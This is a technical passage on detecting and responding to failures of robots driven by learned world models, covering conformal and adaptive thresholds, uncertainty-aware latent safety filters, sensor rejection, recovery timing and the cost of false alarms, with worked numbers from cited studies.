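Small calibration sets give weak guarantees. With seven runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is one in eight. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 30 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true share of normal runs below the threshold varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

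In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 83 normal runs of a two-armed robot that a remote technician steered to plug in data-centre cables. They compared two signals, the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the next step and the prediction error after that step. They set the thresholds on only seven normal runs, with a target false-alarm rate of 15%, and tested them on seven other normal runs and nine failures, mostly dropped cables. The results are averages over 32 ways of splitting the normal runs.

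| Signal | Normal runs classed correctly | Failures detected | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

One failure out of nine is 11 percentage points, so the gap in detection is less than one run. In an example that Ward and colleagues describe in detail, the uncertainty rose before the grippers dropped the cable. It also rose during grasps that the technician stopped without harm. It returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of the image, so an alarm should stay on until somebody has checked the robot.

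In a simulated pushing task, the model's uncertainty rose when Ward and colleagues reduced the block's friction, and also when they changed only its colour. The model had never trained on low friction. It probably responded to the lower friction because its inputs include a window of recent motion, which looked unusual once the block had begun to slide. Before the first slide, that window would have looked normal.

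#### Adaptive thresholds

A threshold from last month's runs may no longer fit once the camera ages or the weather changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust it after every prediction. At time $t$, the threshold is the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past scores. If the new score exceeds it, the step counts as a miss and $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$. Otherwise it is a hit and $\mathrm{err}_t = 0$. The level then changes to

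$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ the step size.

With a target of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, a miss changes the level by $0.05 \times (0.2 - 1) = -0.04$ and a hit changes it by $0.05 \times 0.2 = +0.01$. A miss at level 0.20 therefore lowers the level to 0.16 and raises the threshold from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past scores. Four hits return the level to 0.20, so the level has no net change when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row lower the level from 0.20 to zero, where the threshold becomes infinite.

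The method keeps the long-run miss rate near the target whatever the data. The level can never leave the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$, because an infinite threshold allows no more misses and a threshold of minus infinity allows no more hits. Since the level's total change is $\gamma$ times the sum of $\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t$, that sum is bounded too. When the level starts at $\alpha$, this gives

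$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the values above, the right-hand side is $17/T$. After 1,000 steps the miss rate is within 1.7 percentage points of 20%, but after 100 steps it could be from 3% to 37%. A robot that acts 15 times per second takes 100 steps in less than seven seconds. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods without the strong assumptions the original method needed for them.

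Because the threshold adapts, misses are a poor warning of a lasting fault. If a car stays on ice, the threshold rises until misses occur on only about one step in five, as they do on a dry road. The evidence of the fault is then the size of the threshold.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

Some monitors go straight from the signal to a safer action. They build on a latent safety filter, which starts from a classifier $\ell(z)$ that gives a negative number for latent states in which the machine has failed. A second network learns the safety value

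$$V(z_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\ \max_a V(\hat{z}_{t+1})\Big\},$$

which is the lowest value of $\ell$ that the machine will reach from $z_t$ if it always takes the safest action. A negative value means that the model predicts failure whatever the machine does. Before each step, the filter predicts the state that the planned action leads to. If the value there exceeds a small margin $\delta$, the machine carries out the plan, and otherwise it takes the safest action instead. The value network trains on the world model's rollouts, so a model that is wrong about braking also gives wrong safety values.

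#### UNISafe

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat unfamiliar states as failures. Their method, UNISafe, replaces $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $u$ is the disagreement within an ensemble, $\epsilon$ is a conformal threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the result is negative, as it would be after a crash. Because the safety value looks ahead, the filter also avoids actions that would lead to such a state later.

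To compute $u$, they subtract the average entropy of the members' individual predictions from the entropy of their pooled prediction. This removes most of the noise that each member already predicts. Each calibration run's score is the 95th percentile across its steps (the 90th in their hardware test), so a few erratic steps do not determine the threshold, but up to 5% of the steps in a normal run may exceed it.

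In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the outcomes from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with plain variance among members | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The plain-variance version had slightly fewer failures, but it left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Seo and colleagues then used a real robot arm to replay 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter for known failures.

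UNISafe assumes that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation. It also depends on an ensemble, whose members can share the same error, so invisible ice would not raise its score.

#### Judging safety by the worst plausible state

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the error that the machine has actually observed. At each step their filter computes $e_t = \|z_t - \hat{z}_t\|$ and updates an adaptive conformal threshold $q$ with the target and step size from the example above. It then considers every latent state within that distance of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them:

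$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max})} V(z).$$

The cap $q_{\max}$, which comes from calibration runs, keeps the search away from latent states that match no physical state. Suppose the value at the predicted state is 0.6, it falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the margin $\delta$ is 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.45, which is above $\delta$, so the planned action goes ahead. If recent errors widen the radius to 2, the lowest value is 0, which is below $\delta$, so the safest action replaces the plan.

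Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simple simulated car that steers around an obstacle. The world model learned from 1,500 runs at normal speed. In the test, the car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble score that UNISafe uses stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle, and a map of the score showed no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the area.

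Another method, ACoFi, adapts its safety margin when the value network's estimates are inconsistent from one step to the next. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because the estimates were consistent but wrong in the same way, and that car also crashed. The latent prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows how an ensemble can miss a change that the latent prediction error reveals immediately.

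Next, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the other methods. Cao and Bansal then created larger errors by changing the model's time step or feeding it old observations. Under these shifts, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because its disagreement score kept crossing the threshold and the filter repeatedly overrode the task controller. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the filter for known failures. It also left more tasks unfinished than it had with ordinary errors, partly because the task controller had never learned to resume after an intervention.

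The hardware test consisted of 480 runs in which a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions, with each of four filters.

- **Normal conditions.** All four filters rescued a significant number of throws that would have missed.
- **A sudden jerk of the dustpan.** Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still rescued many throws, while the other two were largely unable to.
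- **Observations ten steps old.** Cao and Bansal's filter still rescued a significant number. The best of the others rescued half as many.

The replays followed recorded commands instead of reacting to the new situation, so they could not reproduce the stalling from the simulation. The stale observations imitate a delay, which is a different fault from a missing feature of the world. Each decision took about 40 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as with the other filters but within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps per second.

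The filter's formal guarantee limits how often the latent error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. For a 100-step run with the simulated arm's settings, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 47% of steps. The guarantee also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, and the filter can break that assumption by taking recovery actions that the calibration runs lack. If a fault moves the real state farther from the prediction than the cap $q_{\max}$, the search does not include that state. The filter also cannot respond directly to a feature that the encoder drops.

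### Trusting the prediction over the sensor

A large residual can also come from a broken sensor, in which case the agent should reject the observation and trust its model. Zollicoffer and colleagues designed an agent that discards surprising observations. If it has several sensors, it looks for the subset with the lowest Bayesian surprise, the divergence defined earlier. They prepare the agent to work with only some of its sensors by hiding random ones during training.

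An agent with a single camera uses a different test. The model reconstructs the current image without using its memory of earlier images. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent tries a cleaned-up version of the image. If that version also fails the test, the agent ignores the image and continues from its own prediction until an acceptable image arrives.

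Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this with glare, jitter, blocked views and other corruptions. In a simulated four-lane driving task, the single-camera agent scored highest under every type of noise they tried. In the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always worked.

The same rule can remove the evidence of a blind spot. Suppose a car on ice has a camera that shows a normal road and a speed sensor that correctly shows almost no slowing. The speed reading contradicts the dry-road prediction, so the rule leaves it out when selecting the subset with the least surprise. After one second of full braking from 20 metres per second, the model predicts a speed of 12.2 metres per second, but the real speed is 18.0 and the car is 2.9 metres farther along than predicted.

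The single-camera test has a different weakness, which is that it depends on whether an image looks familiar. It would accept the normal-looking icy road but might reject a clear picture of a fallen tree if the training data contained nothing like it.

A second instrument that works on a different principle helps tell the two causes apart. If satellite positioning agrees with the speed sensor, the model is probably wrong. If it agrees with the model instead, the sensor is more likely at fault. Until the cause is known, slowing down is safer than discarding the reading. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest taking a conservative action, such as pulling over, when an observation is rejected.

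### When the evidence comes too late

A machine can observe a prediction error only after it has acted. In the earlier braking example, the car has to stop within 110 metres, and the planner intends to drive 80 metres before braking. The first tenth of a second of full braking gives a residual of +0.59 metres per second, which is clear evidence if the sensor noise is 0.1. But only 30 metres remain and the car needs about 102 to stop, so even a perfect detector could not prevent the accident.

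A brief brake test at the start would change this. If the car brakes fully for a tenth of a second, it gets the same residual with 108 metres left and needs another 100 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time if it keeps braking. The test has to be firm because gentle braking slows the car equally on ice and on a dry road. It also reveals the grip only where the car brakes.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how late in a task robot arms could still recover. The arms were controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and the controller at regular checkpoints, then restarted from each checkpoint several times with small random changes to the actions. They counted a checkpoint as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the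 success rate was at least 50%.

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the robot does next. In only 14 of 66 failed runs by one controller was there a checkpoint from which the robot could have recovered by carrying on. That number rose to 34 when the robot could choose between carrying on and a scripted manoeuvre that could release the object and draw the arm back. But the script could also do harm. For a weakened version of the controller, the number of recoverable failures fell from 51 to 41 out of 87 when the robot used the script instead of carrying on.

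### Rare faults and false alarms

Suppose 1% of episodes are faulty, and a monitor detects 90% of those but also raises an alarm in 5% of normal episodes. In 1,000 episodes, it detects 9 of the 10 faulty ones and raises about 50 false alarms in the 990 normal ones, so 9 of roughly 59 alarms are real, or about 15%. If only one episode in 1,000 is faulty, the share falls to about 2%.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9% for half the alarms to be real at the original fault rate. Conformal calibration needs at least 109 normal runs to guarantee a rate that low. Another option is to require two monitors to agree. If both had the original rates and made independent mistakes, 77% of the joint alarms would be real, and the pair would detect 81% of faults. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that shared sensing, model or timing failures can defeat several safeguards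 at once. Two monitors that use the same encoder are therefore unlikely to make independent mistakes.

#### What a false alarm costs

Whether a low share of true alarms is acceptable depends on the cost of responding. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a robot that stops and starts the task again after each alarm. Acting on alarms is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stays below

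$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{K},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures detected, $c$ is the cost of one step, $T_f - t_d$ is the number of steps saved by stopping a failed run early, and $K$ is the cost of an unnecessary restart.

For one monitor, $p$ was 0.137 and $d$ was 0.879. An alarm saved 87 steps on average, with each step equivalent to about 0.00103 restarts, and $K$ was 1.24 restarts. The limit on the false-alarm rate is therefore 1.0%. The researchers had set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and in the test it reached 7.25%, so acting on its alarms was worse than ignoring them. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would be only 2.0% to 3.3% on the two main test sets.

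These limits are strict because every failure in the study was a timeout, which wastes time but causes no damage. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten restarts, and every correct alarm came early enough to prevent it. The damage would raise both the benefit of a correct alarm and the expected loss from each new attempt. With the other numbers unchanged, the limit would rise from 1.0% to about 50%. A monitor could therefore be worth using on a car even if it isn't worth using on a robot that sorts blocks.

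#### Testing in closed loop

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that good detection scores did not predict useful interventions. The five kinds of monitor they tested passed 61 of 75 tests of detection and timing, but none of the 15 corresponding cost tests showed a clear benefit over never intervening.

Part of the reason is that failed runs always lasted the full 220 steps. A score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC 1.000). When the researchers compared runs only over an early part of the task, the AUROC of one real monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637. They also recommend comparing a monitor's timing with that of random alarms. In one group of tests, a random alarm came after the last recoverable checkpoint in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so a late alarm does not by itself mean a monitor is worse than chance.

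The thresholds also transferred poorly to new runs. One type of monitor, calibrated for a 5% false-alarm rate, had a rate of 26.5% on tasks it had not trained on. Engineers should therefore use the false-alarm rate they measure on separate runs when deciding whether to act on an alarm.

### Choosing a response

Stopping is the obvious response for a robot arm, which can usually hold still without danger. It is less suitable for a drone in the air, and a car on ice can't stop quickly. Stopping also leaves the task unfinished.

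Falling back on a cautious controller keeps the machine moving, but that controller may have learned from the same world model. If the model is wrong about grip, the fallback may steer too sharply. Seo and colleagues therefore also check the fallback. The robot follows its plan if the safety value is high enough. If the value is too low, the robot takes the fallback action, provided that the ensemble's predictions of the result agree. If they disagree, the robot halts and asks a person for help. On the Jenga task, the robot kept working when the target block had a slightly unfamiliar colour and halted when the scene looked very different. This check again depends on disagreement, so it can miss an error that the whole ensemble shares.

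Replanning is useful when a plan no longer fits the situation, for example because an object has slipped. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts up to 64 actions together with the images that should follow. During execution, a small network compares the latest real image with the predicted ones, and also considers the remaining actions and the instruction. If it scores the plan below 0.5, the robot plans again. The table shows results on 50 simulated tasks with randomised scenes, all with the same underlying model.

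| When the robot replans | Success | Plans per task |
|---|---|---|
| After every 16 actions | 83.8% | 4.76 |
| After every 64 actions | 87.4% | 1.68 |
| When real and predicted latent states differ too much | 85.4% | 1.77 |
| When the small network's score is low | 88.2% | 1.69 |

Replanning on a simple mismatch gave a lower success rate than carrying out all 64 actions. Many mismatches are harmless, and a small one can be serious if it affects the robot's grip on an object. The trained network did only slightly better than the fixed 64 actions here, but Wang and colleagues also found that it outperformed both fixed lengths on a real two-armed robot.

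Replanning can't fix a blind spot, because the new plan comes from the same model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to correct the model's state with each new observation before it guides the next action. If the fault is in how the machine carries out commands, a method such as ACTUS can correct the commands instead.

Asking a person makes sense when the machine can wait safely and the cause is unclear. People can recognise causes that the model cannot represent, but they need time, and when faults are rare, most requests will be false alarms. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) reduces this burden by using conformal thresholds to separate known failures from new anomalies. An inspection robot can then handle known failures with prepared responses and ask a person only about the new anomalies.

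Of these responses, only collecting data can remove the blind spot, though it does not help the run in progress. After an alarm, the machine can save the data listed in the earlier recording protocol, from before and after the event. If conditions are safe, it can also repeat the action at low speed to check whether the error recurs. The engineer then has to add the new runs to the training data, or add a sensor if the original ones never measured the missing feature. After repairing the model, the engineer also has to recalibrate the threshold.
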